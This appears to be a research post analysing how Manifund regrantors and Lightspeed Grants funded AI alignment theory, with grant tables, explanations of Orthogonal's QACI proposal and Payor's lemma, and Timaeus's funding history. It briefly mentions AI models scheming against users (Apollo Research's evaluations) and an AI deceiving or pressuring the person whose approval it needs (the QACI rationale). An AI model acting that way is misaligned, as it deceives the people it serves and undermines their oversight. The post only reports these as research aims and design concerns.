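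Kosoy's work is a good test of the argument for regranting because few people can judge it. The Long-Term Future Fund had supported Kosoy anyway, largely on trust. The regrantors could have done the same but apparently did not.

Regrantors may have assumed that someone so well known could raise money elsewhere. That would fit Manifund's advice to look for projects that larger funders haven't noticed. They may also have had no personal connection to the project, or thought the research too far from today's AI systems. The first explanation would reassure other theorists, but it doesn't apply to Rapoport, who was much less well known.

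### People first, theory second

The regrantors' reasons are trust in the people, the promise of the research, the opinions of others, neglect by other funders, and low cost. The table compares eight grants of $10,000 or more for which a regrantor explained their reasons in some detail.

| Grant and regrantor | People | Research agenda | Others' opinions | Neglect | Low cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
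| Developmental interpretability, 2023 (Kidd) | Yes | Promising, but not fully understood | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Disempowerment (Hubinger) | Yes, mainly the mentors | Doubtful | – | – | – |
| Guide to singular learning theory (Gleave) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | – | Yes |
| Timaeus, 2024 (Gleave) | Yes | Doubtful | – | – | – |
| Move to Montreal (Gleave) | Yes | Doubtful | Yes | – | Yes |
| PIBBSS, 2024 (Kidd) | Yes | Left to experts | Yes | Yes | – |
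| Acausal interactions (Larsen) | Yes | Promising | Yes | – | – |
| Virtue-ethical rationality (Leech) | Yes | Intriguing | – | Yes | Yes |

Trust in the people involved was a reason in all eight cases, and usually the main one. In six of them, the regrantor either doubted the theory or admitted to not understanding it well enough to judge. Manifund asks for reservations on its form, and a conscientious regrantor will find some, so this pattern may be slightly exaggerated. But "I don't entirely grasp this" is a stronger admission than the form requires. Some regrantors surely also knew more about the research than they wrote down. For example, Hubinger had supervised Hoogland's work.

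This changes the argument that a donor should find the few people who can judge a new theory and let them decide. With the possible exceptions of Hubinger and Larsen, the regrantors who funded theory could judge theorists rather than the theories themselves. A donor can still gain from that. Leech knew something important about Grietzer that no committee would have found in the application, and Hubinger's demand for experienced mentors is a sensible safeguard when the value of a result is hard to predict. But Habryka used much the same skill for the Long-Term Future Fund, so it doesn't by itself require letting individuals decide alone.

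Relying on people also makes it harder to get funding for a theorist who has a good idea but no mentor and no friends among the regrantors. Such a theorist has only the idea to offer, and the regrantors often said they couldn't evaluate ideas of this kind.

### How much of the money went to theory

Regrantors gave about $214,000 to the three theory projects of 2023, or 11% of the roughly $1.9 million they gave that year. In the 2025 programme they gave $170,000 out of $2.0 million to five theory projects, or between 8% and 9%. In between, Gleave made grants to Timaeus and for the move to Montreal, and Kidd made one to PIBBSS. Gleave also gave $1,500 to send a researcher to a conference with a paper Gleave considered good but very theoretical. All these grants total about $470,000, or 9% of the $5.1 million that regrantors had given by mid-2026. A few smaller grants from 2024 might raise the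 figure slightly.

The estimate depends a good deal on what counts as theory. Developmental interpretability involves many experiments, so a narrower definition could exclude it and the guide to its mathematics, which would lower the share to about 5%. A broader definition could include Forethought, which received $365,000 in the 2025 programme, more than twice as much as the five theory projects combined. Counting it would raise theory's share of that programme to about 27%. But Forethought works mostly on strategy, and little of its work is about how to build an aligned system.

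Two projects with more practical aims received more than all the theory grants combined. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* lists $335,000 from three regrantors in 2023 for Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against their users. It also lists $190,000 from Dan Hendrycks in January 2024 for the WMDP benchmark, about 3,600 questions that measure a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects. Tristan Hume, one of Apollo's backers, praised the founders' record, as regrantors usually did with theorists. He was equally enthusiastic about the research, which he thought a group outside the big AI companies could do well without much computing power. In 2023, no regrantor argued as confidently that a theory project would be useful.

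Theory's share was small because few regrantors chose it, and those who did usually spent more on other things. The grants themselves were larger than average. The five theory projects in the 2025 programme received eight payments averaging about $21,000, compared with about $14,000 across all 146 grants. Ngo gave $15,000 to Groundless and $100,000 to Apart Research, whose culture of hands-on experimentation he praised. Leech gave $35,000 in two theory grants and $97,000 towards a feature film about people gradually losing control to AI.

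Most of the money for theory came from very few people. Hubinger gave $160,000 of the $214,000 that theory received in 2023. In the 2025 programme, Larsen gave $80,000 of the $170,000, which was four-fifths of Larsen's grants. If Manifund had picked someone else instead of either regrantor, theorists might have received half as much that year or less.

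## Theory projects that the Lightspeed round paid for

In its 2023 round, Lightspeed recommended $1.51 million for seven speculative theory projects, more than three times as much as Manifund's regrantors have given to such work since their programme began. The largest recommendation of the whole round, $493,000, was for Orthogonal, a new organisation that wanted to write a goal for a superintelligent AI entirely in mathematics.

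Unlike Manifund's regrantors, Lightspeed's evaluators mostly did not publish their reasons for such grants, so any account of why they chose these projects has to start from what they could have read in July 2023. Much of that material is public for two of the seven projects.

### Seven grants and a missing announcement

The sums come from the Survival and Flourishing Fund's table for the second half of 2023, which lists Lightspeed's grants beside its own.

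| Entry in the table | First tranche | Total | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal | $438,000 | $493,000 | General support |
| Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience (ALTER) | $316,900 | $339,900 | General support |
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $203,200 | $269,200 | To be announced |
| Payor Alignment Research | $210,000 | $266,000 | To be announced |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $85,400 | $100,400 | To be announced |
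| Fox Agency Research | $31,500 | $32,500 | To be announced |
| Agency Foundations Hackathon | $9,000 | $9,000 | To be announced |
| All seven | $1,294,000 | $1,510,000 | |

For the last five projects, the table refers readers to a Lightspeed announcement that seems never to have appeared. When someone helping to compile a guide to AI safety funding asked for a list of the grants, Lightcone pointed to the SFF table. It agreed that it should have published its own table, but said this had seemed less urgent once SFF had included the grants. Lightcone also said it might soon release a retrospective on the round, but there is no sign of one.

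A shortage of staff time seems a better explanation than privacy, since Lightcone had no money to keep the programme running. Privacy is unlikely to be the main reason because Habryka told applicants in his launch post, *Launching Lightspeed Grants (Apply by July 6th)*, that Lightcone, the evaluators or the funders might publish evaluations, and the form had a separate field for confidential information.

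The launch post gives some idea of one evaluator's taste. In it, Habryka listed seven earlier grants, made by the Long-Term Future Fund and SFF, that he thought were particularly good examples of what Lightspeed wanted to fund. They included a podcast, a training programme, a forecasting website and a group developing vaccines that people could give themselves. Only one was close to alignment theory: $72,000 for a retreat for the winners of a contest on "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. It would have been hard to predict from this list that the round's largest grant would go to theory. Another evaluator may have favoured theory, or Habryka may have found better theory among the applications than he expected.

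Habryka wanted applicants to do little more than explain why their project was a good idea and why they were the right people for it, and give a very rough budget. To examine a theory in detail, an evaluator would therefore have had to look up the applicant's published work or ask someone who knew it.

Very little is public about most of the seven projects. The Jha grant was for agent foundations, which MIRI had pursued, and the Fox grant and the hackathon appear to have been too. The hackathon received the smallest sum, and the table doesn't name its organisers. Hebbar's $269,200 was the third-largest theory grant, but the table describes the research only as "Cognition Theory". ALTER, an organisation, received general support, which the table doesn't break down by activity.

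### What a listed sum means

Each entry in the Lightspeed column gives the total recommendation, with the first-tranche amount in parentheses. The rest is the second tranche. Recipients weren't always due the total, but they were for six of the seven theory projects.

Orthogonal is the exception, because it had also received a $275,000 speculation grant. As with MATS, that grant exceeded Lightspeed's second tranche (here $55,000) and the SFF evaluators' recommendation combined, so it replaced both. Orthogonal was therefore due its first tranche of $438,000 plus the $275,000 speculation grant, or $713,000.

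The $1.51 million figure is therefore lower than the $1.73 million the seven projects were due in total. It also slightly overstates what Lightspeed itself contributed, because the $55,000 was never paid separately.

SFF's own evaluators, who knew about Lightspeed's grant, recommended no funding for Orthogonal. They may have thought it already had enough money.

Researchers could also end up with less than the listed sum. The application form asked individuals to include payroll costs and self-employment taxes in their budgets, so a grant of $100,400 would not provide a salary of that size. Hack Club Bank charged a fee for receiving money on behalf of some applicants without a charity. The table shows what the organisers intended to pay, not whether the money arrived.

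### How much of the round was theory

The seven projects account for 16% of the $9.62 million. Judging by their labels or their recipients' published work, they appear to be mathematical or conceptual research on agents, minds or goals, with no sign of experiments on existing AI systems.

Counting two of these projects as theory is debatable. ALTER could have spent its general support on other work. The label "Payor Alignment Research" could describe almost anything, and it is counted because James Payor, an alignment mathematician, had published relevant results that year. Without these two, theory's share falls to 9%.

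Five other entries combine theory with experiments, or leave the balance between them unclear:

| Entry in the table | Total | Reason for leaving it out of the narrower count |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) | $231,500 | General support for a whole research group |
| Shard Theory Model Internals | $116,500 | Apparently a study of existing networks |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 | Labelled as interpretability |
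| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | A field that relies on experiments |
| Timaeus | $29,400 | A field that relies on experiments |

Adding them brings the total to $2.01 million, or 21%. The shard theory grant shows why it is hard to separate theory from empirical work. Shard theory is a conceptual account of how training might give a neural network many partial values that become active in different situations, but the words "model internals" suggest that this grant paid for looking inside real networks. Timaeus grew out of the team that Hubinger had funded through Manifund to study singular learning theory. Lightspeed gave it a small sum, all in the second tranche, while SFF's evaluators recommended $426,000.

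Manifund's regrantors gave 11% of their 2023 money to theory if developmental interpretability counts as theory, and Lightspeed gave about 17%. If it doesn't count, the shares fall to about 3% for Manifund and 16% for Lightspeed. Lightspeed gave theory a larger share either way, and the gap was widest for the theory furthest from experiment.

These percentages could still be too low. Six more entries, worth $584,200 in total, have only labels such as "AI Safety Research" or "Alignment Research". If all of them were theory, the share under the narrower definition would rise from 16% to 22%, so the missing announcement affects the estimate about as much as the choice of what to count as theory.

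All seven theory projects were in the first tranche and made up 23% of it, but they received only about 5% of the second. Since evaluators spend their budgets on their favourite projects first, at least one evaluator must have ranked several of these projects quite high. A theorist who needs one salary has little use for more money once the first tranche has covered most of it, so the later drop doesn't show that the evaluators had lost enthusiasm.

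### Orthogonal's mathematical goal

*Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change* (carado, 2023) came out two months before applications closed, so evaluators could have read its case for Orthogonal's research. It divides the task into two parts. Orthogonal would write a goal that leads to a good world if an AI pursues it, and design an AI that accepts and pursues such a goal.

Orthogonal wanted the goal to consist entirely of mathematics because a mathematical expression keeps its meaning even if the AI's concepts change as it learns. An AI trained to protect people, for example, might later adopt a description of the world in which nothing corresponds neatly to its old concept of a person, and nobody could predict what it would then protect.

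But nobody knows how to write human values as a formula. Orthogonal's proposed solution, QACI, uses a formula to refer to the answer that a particular human would give after a very long time to think. The letters stand for "question-answer counterfactual interval", and the idea works roughly as follows:

1. Before anyone launches the AI, a computer generates a random file several gigabytes long, called the question. A person opens it, has about a week to think, and saves another file, called the answer. In reality the question is only noise, so the answer is of no interest.
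2. A formula searches mathematical descriptions of possible worlds for the question file. It considers pairs of programs, one that extracts the file from a complete description of a world, and one that rebuilds the world with a different file in its place.
3. The formula replaces the noise with a real request, such as "return a good scoring of actions". It then follows the altered world forwards to the answer that the person would have saved.
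4. The person can answer with a finished rule for scoring actions, or with an expression that puts a new question to the same person in another altered week.
5. The final rule gives every action open to the AI a score between 0 and 1. The AI chooses the action that it expects to score highest, and then halts.

The file has to be long and random so that it can identify our world. In the full mathematical version, *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson give more weight to short, fast programs. A program could contain its own copy of the file, but it would then be gigabytes long and have almost no weight. Nearly all the weight goes to programs that find the file in the world they are examining. The same file is extremely unlikely to occur anywhere else by chance, so finding it also singles out our world from all the possible ones.

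Some uncertainty about which candidate world is right will remain, so the formula combines the scoring rules from different candidates. Suppose one candidate has 80% of the weight, and the person's rule in it scores action A at 0.9 and action B at 0.4. Another has 20% of the weight, with scores of 0.1 and 0.6. The weighted average is 0.74 for A and 0.44 for B, so the AI should choose A. Leake and Persson also consider replacing the average with a bargaining rule, which might make it harder to use one scoring rule to threaten another.

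The repeated questions are meant to give the person enough time to think. A person is unlikely to work out in one week what a superintelligent AI should do, but could pass notes to a version of themselves with a fresh week. A thousand such weeks would add up to about 19 years of thought, which no one would have to live through. The person could also ask several versions of themselves the same question, in case one had an accident.

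The timing protects the person from the AI. An AI that needs a living person's approval has a reason to deceive or pressure them. Under QACI, the real week is over before the AI starts, so the AI cannot change it. Other AI systems might still try to interfere by filling the future with files that resemble valid answers. Leake and Persson therefore require a long cryptographic signature on each answer and weight the formula toward the answer closest in time to the question.

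No computer could carry out this calculation, because it covers the histories of entire universes. Orthogonal expected the AI to make good guesses about the result, just as a person can guess what a friend would say without simulating the friend's brain.

### What an evaluator could make of QACI

The main objection to QACI is that it solves only one of Orthogonal's two problems, how to specify a goal for an AI. The other is how to build an AI that will pursue whatever goal its designers write down. Nobody knew how to do that, and without such an AI even a perfect goal is useless. Leake and Persson's mathematics represents the AI by a single symbol, which stands for a program that tries to find an action with a high score. The formula doesn't address the difficulties of making such a program or of stopping it from pursuing something else.

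In *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*, Orthogonal accepts that current AI systems are not agents pursuing a coherent goal, and treats them as possible tools for designing a new kind of system. It doubts that the plan would succeed in more than half of possible futures, "or maybe even >10%".

One of Orthogonal's arguments was that the absence of strongly goal-directed AI is little evidence of how hard such AI is to build. If somebody had built it without solving alignment, nobody would be alive to notice. A reader objected that this relies on an unverifiable claim about parallel branches of the universe, and that people can defend short timelines without it. The objection seems right. At most, the argument removes one reason to think that such AI is far away, without giving any reason to think that it is near.

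Another reader asked Orthogonal to try its method on something easier first, such as defining the goal of making as much diamond as possible, a standard toy problem in the field. Orthogonal replied that this was harder than alignment, because diamond needs a definition that survives any change in our understanding of physics, whereas a huge random file is comparatively easy to identify. It added that a weaker AI could still be useful under QACI, for instance by writing a textbook or advice for people to read. That is a reasonable defence of the target, but even the weaker AI would have to pursue a formula, so an evaluator still had no small experiment to ask for.

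A third criticism was that human morality depends on fuzzy judgments that no simple formula can capture. QACI partly avoids this problem because its formula refers to a person's judgment rather than replacing it. But the person still has to turn that judgment into a rule for scoring actions.

A generalist with hundreds of other applications to read would also have found the mathematics difficult. One reader of Leake and Persson's post called it "heavy on math but light on explaining what it's even trying to do", saw no purpose in the cryptographic signatures, and couldn't find out what QACI stood for. An evaluator could have learned from the post that Leake and Persson were serious and able to define things carefully, but would have needed much longer to decide whether the formula would pick out the intended person in the intended world.

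Orthogonal's views also conflicted with those behind other grants in the round. It considered it harmful to publish most attempts to control the internals of current AI systems. Lightspeed paid for at least seven projects with "interpretability" in their labels, a field whose researchers study those internals and usually publish their findings. A committee looking for a consistent strategy might have hesitated to fund both, but under Lightspeed's refund formula each project needed only one evaluator who wanted to fund it.

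### Programs that prove they will cooperate

James Payor's published work was much easier to check. The SFF table gives no first name for the recipient of the $266,000, so it is likely but not certain that the grant went to him.

Payor's result concerns programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two such programs are not copies of each other, but face the same choice between cooperating and defecting as the two copies in separate rooms. A program could safely cooperate only with exact copies of itself, but it would then defect against one that differed by a single space. It could instead run the other program's code to see what it will do. But if the other program does the same, each will simulate the other simulating it, and neither will finish.

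Programs can escape this loop by searching for proofs. Suppose each program cooperates if it finds a proof, in a formal system T, that the other will cooperate. Let x be the statement "both cooperate", and let □x mean "T proves x", as before. If T proves x, each program will find the proof it needs, so both will cooperate. T can prove this about the programs, so it proves □x → x. Löb's theorem prevents a machine from proving a general guarantee of its own reliability, but here it implies that T proves x, so both programs cooperate.

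Payor found a simpler way to reach the same kind of conclusion. The researcher Andrew Critch published Payor's lemma in *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*:

If T proves □(□x → x) → x, then T proves x.

The proof uses two standard facts about provability. If T proves a statement p, it also proves □p, because the proof can be checked within T. If T proves p → q, it also proves □p → □q. *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* (Critch, March 2023) puts each step into words for a group deciding whether to cooperate. Critch calls the group "trustworthy" if a proof that everyone will cooperate would guarantee that everyone does (□x → x).

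| Step | T proves | Why | In words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x → (□x → x) | If x is true, anything implies x | A group that cooperates is trustworthy |
| 2 | □x → □(□x → x) | Step 1 and the second fact | A group that provably cooperates is provably trustworthy |
| 3 | □(□x → x) → x | Assumption | A provably trustworthy group cooperates |
| 4 | □x → x | Steps 2 and 3 | The group is trustworthy |
| 5 | □(□x → x) | Step 4 and the first fact | The group is provably trustworthy |
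| 6 | x | Steps 3 and 5 | The group cooperates |

Critch used the lemma to show how three or more programs can cooperate, even if they use different formal systems, as long as each system includes ordinary arithmetic. Each program cooperates if it can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. If every program can prove this, they all cooperate, which is the assumption in step 3, and the lemma then shows that they will. Critch counts about six lines of logic for this, compared with about 18 for a proof that first establishes Löb's theorem. Payor's six steps also avoid the specially constructed sentence, referring to its own provability, that the usual proof of Löb's theorem requires. Some self-reference remains because the programs reason about one another.

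*Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (Payor, 2023), published later in March by the lemma's discoverer, presents five related ways for programs to cooperate. Payor had explained the underlying idea in the discussion of Critch's post. A program should examine the other program's reasoning, but assume that whenever the other checks whether the first will cooperate, the answer is yes. This breaks the loop of simulations after one round.

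One rule of this kind makes program A cooperate with program B exactly when A can prove "if A provably cooperates, then B cooperates". In symbols, A ↔ □(□A → B). Nobody can exploit a program that follows this rule. If A cooperates, it has found a proof of □A → B. Anyone can verify that proof and A's rule, so A's cooperation is provable, and T can prove that it is provable. Combining this with the first proof gives a proof that B cooperates. If T proves only true statements, A therefore never cooperates with a program that defects.

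A reader worried that A might cooperate for a silly reason. An "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false, so A could satisfy its rule by proving that it will never provably cooperate. The reply was that Löb's theorem rules this out, since a consistent system cannot prove that it has no proof of a given statement. The worry still shows that the rule only approximates what Payor wanted, which was a program that chooses mutual cooperation because it recognizes that it is possible.

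An evaluator could have checked the lemma in ten minutes. The lemma would have been good evidence that Payor could find a short, true result in a subject other researchers had already studied closely. The value of further research was harder to judge. The symbol □ allows proofs of any length, but real programs have limited time. Critch was still working on a version for proofs of limited length and had not written out the calculations precisely. Payor suspected that the assumption used to break the loop was too strong and would make some programs defect unnecessarily.

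Real agents are also uncertain about each other, and Löb's theorem works poorly under uncertainty. Someone can be confident that their opinion of a statement is accurate while thinking the statement is probably false. Löb's theorem doesn't allow for this, because in a formal system, trusting a belief about x amounts to believing x. Small differences in the strength of two programs' formal systems can therefore determine whether they cooperate. In *Comparing Payor & Löb*, Abram Demski thought Payor's lemma looked much easier to extend to probabilities, but had not yet found a way to turn it into a general method for making decisions.

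## Whether larger funders had turned these projects down

The significance of a small grant to a theorist depends on whether a larger funder had already examined and rejected the research or had never received an application from the theorist. People may say in both cases that the larger funder "passed on" the project, a phrase that can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | What happened | What would show it |
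|---|---|---|
| Refused | The project applied and the funder said no | A statement from the applicant or the funder |
| Never asked | The project did not apply | The applicant's account of where it applied |
| Out of range | The funder rarely considers projects so small or so new | The funder's rules or its usual grants |
| Funded later | The funder paid nothing at the start but did afterwards | A dated record of the later grant |

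A larger funder's refusal counts somewhat against a project because it involves a judgment about the research, but it also makes it more likely that the work would never have happened without the small grant. If a project never applied to the larger funder, the lack of a larger grant isn't evidence about its quality. If the larger funder funds the project a year or two later, the small grant may mainly have let the work start earlier.

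Applicants couldn't always tell whether they had been turned down or were still waiting for a decision. When the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) put many acceptable grants on hold in 2023, one applicant commented on its report (Long-Term Future Fund, 2023) that they had applied at the end of April and received neither a rejection nor notice of a delay.

Some projects were probably too small for Open Philanthropy. According to the LTFF, the foundation's AI safety grants tended to be in the high hundreds of thousands or low millions of dollars, so people who needed less wouldn't get them. The grants that Open Philanthropy lists from around early 2025 do include some smaller ones, such as $20,000 in prizes for a hackathon and $70,000 to improve an Epoch AI benchmark. But the foundation also gave Epoch AI $4.1 million in general support, and a small grant is easier to approve when the organisation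 is familiar.

A reader commenting on a Manifund case study (2026) recalled that some of SFF's evaluators say they are less likely to fund a project if they expect Coefficient Giving to fund it. Evaluators who do this will tend to pick projects they expect Coefficient Giving not to fund, even if nobody there has seen them.

### Timaeus, from $143,200 to Resolution

Timaeus, Hoogland's organisation, has the fullest public funding history of any of the theory grantees.

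| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Four Manifund regrantors | $143,200 |
| Late 2023 | SFF's evaluators | $426,000 |
| Late 2023 | Lightspeed, second tranche | $29,400 |
| 2024 | Donors and regrantors on Manifund | $80,680 |
| January 2025 | Open Philanthropy, two grants | $1,557,000 |
| 2025 | Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving, reported only by Manifund | About $2 million |
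| 2026 | Tallinn and Moskovitz, through SFF | At least $513,000 |
| July 2026 | Coefficient Giving, to Resolution | $108 million, plus up to $52 million |

The table omits some money whose amount is not public, including a grant from the LTFF.

In its Manifund application, the team mentioned its requests to Lightspeed and SFF but none to Open Philanthropy, which suggests that it hadn't applied there. But the question on the form was about what other funding the project was getting, so the team could have left out an earlier rejection.

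Lightspeed was the funder that most visibly passed on Timaeus at first, awarding it nothing in the first tranche. Its evaluators may have doubted the research or thought that Manifund's regrantors had covered the immediate need. Evaluators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) were much more generous. SFF also lists $20,000 for the organisers of the singular learning theory summit, which Hoogland's team had run, and a speculation grantor had supplied that sum before the round ended. So Manifund's grant may not have been the first money the group received, though Hoogland calls it the first for research.

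Manifund describes the money that followed in autumn 2023 as a $455,000 grant from SFF. That matches the total that SFF's and Lightspeed's evaluators recommended, and Tallinn funded both recommendations.

In mid-2024 Timaeus reported raising $800,000 since October 2023 from Manifund, SFF, the LTFF and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund. Open Philanthropy was still not on the list. The money would last until 1 January 2025. Timaeus's appeal on Manifund that year raised only about 12% of its target, so the smaller funders who had started the project were not meeting its growing budget alone. Open Philanthropy's first recorded grants to Timaeus came in the month the money was due to run out.

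The size of those grants is uncertain. Manifund says that Coefficient Giving made two grants to Timaeus in 2025, of $2 million and $1.5 million. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz does much of his giving, lists two grants in *Timaeus — Operating Expenses* (2025). Open Philanthropy recommended both in January 2025, and they total $1,557,000. Manifund probably counted these as a single grant of $1.5 million. If so, the $2 million grant has no public record.

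The team's figures suggest that the $2 million came later. Early in 2025, Timaeus (2025) put its funding for the year at around $2.5 million from all sources. If both grants Manifund describes had already arrived, the foundation alone would have supplied $3.5 million, though some of that could have been for later years. Manifund may also be mistaken. The foundation's support in 2025 was therefore at least $1,557,000 and probably about $3.5 million.

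In June 2026 Timaeus announced that it was merging into Resolution, a new non-profit, originally called Sequent, that works on alignment theory and related experiments. Four of the seven founding team members Resolution lists came from Timaeus, including Hoogland and Murfet. The other three came from the UK AI Security Institute, including its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, to whom Resolution's research directors report. Resolution wanted 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It argued that alignment theory had no large organisation, and that small groups would struggle to pay for the engineers and computing power needed to automate research.

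A month later Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution. According to Resolution, $108 million of this is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on its success in hiring and its need for computing power. The foundation was Resolution's only funder at the start, and confirmed the grant six weeks after their first conversation. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) quotes the foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, calling it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet".

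Open Philanthropy clearly had no lasting objection to this line of research, but its later grants don't show whether it would have funded the team in August 2023, when the team had a plan and few results. By early 2025 Timaeus had published several papers testing the theory and had applied its measurements to models with billions of parameters. A grantmaker could reasonably have turned the team down in 2023 and funded it in 2025 because of those results. Open Philanthropy's grant may also have come 17 months after Manifund's because nobody had asked earlier or because the foundation was slow. The LTFF says that other funders sometimes take 6 to 24 months to start supporting a new area.

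SFF was a more likely alternative to Manifund than Open Philanthropy was. SFF's money, which came from Tallinn, arrived that autumn, so without Manifund the team would probably have started a little later, unless it was the regrantors' endorsement that persuaded SFF's evaluators.

This affects Manifund's claim that the first Timaeus grant alone repaid its whole regranting programme. Manifund treats Timaeus as if it had been a start-up. It credits the team with a fifth of Resolution's $160 million, or $32 million, and divides that by the roughly $600,000 that Timaeus raised in 2023. At the resulting 53-fold return, the regrantors' $143,000 would have become $7.6 million, more than the programme's total budget of $5.2 million.

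More than a quarter of the result depends on money that Resolution may never receive. With only the $108 million base grant, the return is 36-fold and the regrantors' stake is worth about $5.15 million, slightly less than the programme's budget. The one-fifth share is also a guess, although Manifund considers it conservative because about half the founding team came from Timaeus. More importantly, regrantors get credit in this calculation for reaching a project before Coefficient Giving did. If the project would have reached Coefficient Giving anyway, the early grant only saved time, which could be worth much more or much less than $7.6 million.

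### The other theorists

For most of the other theory projects, there is no public evidence that they applied to Open Philanthropy, so we can't tell whether it turned them down. Smaller funders' decisions are better documented.

Orthogonal's founder, Tamsin Leake, already had research funding from an established fund, the LTFF, as Leake mentioned when introducing the organisation in *Orthogonal* (2023). The amount wouldn't explain a lack of money from Open Philanthropy, because the $713,000 that Orthogonal was due from the 2023 rounds is within the foundation's usual range. Its staff might well have been sceptical, since in 2016 they had doubted MIRI's somewhat similar research. But the foundation later gave MIRI millions of dollars, so those doubts are weak evidence of what its staff would have decided about Orthogonal.

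ALTER's founder, David Manheim, had also received an earlier grant of $80,000 from the LTFF, listed in EA Funds' *May 2021* (2021). The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended at least $60,000 for ALTER in 2025, far less than the $339,900 ALTER got from Lightspeed. The fund's 2026 list includes neither ALTER nor Orthogonal. They may have been turned down or may not have applied.

James Payor did better, with SFF recommending $202,000 for his research in 2025 and $207,000 in 2026, when it described the work as "Formal Verification Foundations Research". SFF also recommended larger sums for two recipients whose Lightspeed grants were on the border between theory and experiment. The Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group (ACS) received $231,500 from Lightspeed, and SFF recommended a further $12,000 for it in 2023, at least $400,000 in 2025 and $1.35 million in 2026. Lightspeed's "Shai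 Interpretability Research" grant probably went to Adam Shai, who co-founded Simplex. SFF recommended $647,000 for Simplex in 2026.

No comparable history is available for the Hebbar, Jha and Fox projects or the hackathon. The 2023 table shows zeros for them in SFF's columns, but it combines the two rounds, and they may have applied only to Lightspeed.

The clearest report of a refusal comes from Leech, who said the usual funders had turned down Grietzer's project on virtue-ethical rationality. Leech didn't name the funders, so even this report doesn't establish that Open Philanthropy was one of them.

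| Project | Earlier or simultaneous support | Later support | Open Philanthropy's early position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timaeus | SFF, for its founders' summit | SFF, LTFF, Open Philanthropy | Probably never asked; funded later |
| Disempowerment | Unknown | $10,000 from Gleave | Unknown; perhaps out of range |
| Guide to singular learning theory | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps out of range |
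| Virtue-ethical rationality | "Usual funders" refused | Unknown | Unknown; perhaps refused |
| Orthogonal | LTFF, for its founder; an SFF speculation grant | No entry in SFF's 2026 list | Unknown |
| ALTER | LTFF, for its founder | SFF in 2025 | Unknown |
| Payor | Unknown | SFF in 2025 and 2026 | Unknown |
| ACS | SFF in 2023 | SFF in 2025 and 2026 | Unknown |
| Shai | Unknown | SFF in 2026, through Simplex | Unknown |
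| Hebbar, Jha, Fox, hackathon | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

We can't infer from the many unknowns that Open Philanthropy was open to these projects. Foundations rarely publish refusals, and applicants have good reasons not to advertise them, so the public record might look much the same if the foundation had rejected every project marked "unknown".

### Apollo Research as a contrast

Apollo Research launched in May 2023 with eight people. According to Manifund, it had $2 million from Open Philanthropy and SFF before the regrantors added their $335,000. SFF's part was probably the $490,000 speculation grant in its table, in which case Open Philanthropy gave about $1.5 million. Lightspeed recommended another $277,169.

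Neither programme, therefore, funded only projects that larger funders had neglected. Manifund finds the Apollo grants less exciting than some of its others because larger funders had not neglected Apollo, though it points out that the regrantors still provided a significant fraction of Apollo's early money. They gave $335,000 on top of the earlier $2 million, or about a seventh of the combined total.

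Open Philanthropy also supported Apollo in 2023, when it was brand new, so being new can't fully explain why Timaeus waited until 2025. Apollo planned experiments on existing models, which may have been easier to judge than the mathematics of singular learning theory. Apollo also needed far more money, enough to justify a foundation's staff time. Or Apollo may simply have applied while Timaeus didn't. The public record doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and only the first would mean that the foundation was avoiding speculative theory.

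### How separate the smaller funders were

A theorist in 2023 could apply to Lightspeed, SFF, the LTFF and Manifund. These funders had donors, applicants and some people in common, so grants from several of them were not fully independent endorsements, and a lack of grants from all of them did not amount to several independent rejections.

Tallinn was the largest funder of both the Lightspeed and SFF rounds, and the two rounds had similar applicants. SFF's evaluators chose their amounts after Lightspeed and aimed for a suitable total for each applicant, counting what Lightspeed had given. If Lightspeed had recommended $200,000 for Timaeus instead of $29,400, SFF might have recommended correspondingly less. The size of an SFF grant in that round is therefore a poor measure of how much SFF's evaluators liked a project compared with how much Lightspeed's did.

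Timaeus's early money came through Manifund, Lightspeed and SFF, but most of it was probably Tallinn's. Hubinger's $100,000 from Manifund came from the anonymous donor D, while the other $43,200 came from the smaller Manifund budgets, which Tallinn mostly funded. With the $455,400 from Lightspeed and SFF, Tallinn's share was as much as 83% of the total. Different people had judged the team, and their opinions could still be informative even if they were spending the same person's money. But a project that none of them liked would have had few other donors to try.

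The LTFF was not separate from these funders either. It received money from Open Philanthropy, and in late 2023 Lightspeed and SFF together recommended $761,659 of Tallinn's money for it. Habryka evaluated grants for both the LTFF and Lightspeed, and the LTFF's chair also worked at Open Philanthropy. EA Funds, which runs the LTFF, announced in 2023 that the chair would step down and that it was unlikely to let anyone hold both jobs in future. One reason was that it wanted to fund work that Open Philanthropy considered less promising. Until then, an LTFF refusal could have partly reflected Open Philanthropy's views.

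Evaluators distributing the same donor's money can still make different funding decisions. Manifund's regrantors gave nothing to Vanessa Kosoy's project in their 2025 programme, but SFF recommended $140,000 of Tallinn's money that year for the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory, which Kosoy leads. A theorist who fails to interest one group has some reason to try another, even if both depend on Tallinn's money.

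By 2026 it was even harder to separate large funders from small ones, because Moskovitz was also giving through SFF. Of the $207,000 for Payor that year, $198,000 came from Moskovitz. So did about $1.6 million for three other agent foundations projects, including $1 million for the research group Dovetail. SFF's evaluators had recommended these grants, so the grants don't show that Coefficient Giving's staff had changed their minds about such theory. But the staff may also have been becoming more open to it. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen describes a five-person group that will continue research in the spirit of MIRI's former team. Coefficient Giving was Resolution's only funder at the start, so its money is probably paying for at least some of this work.

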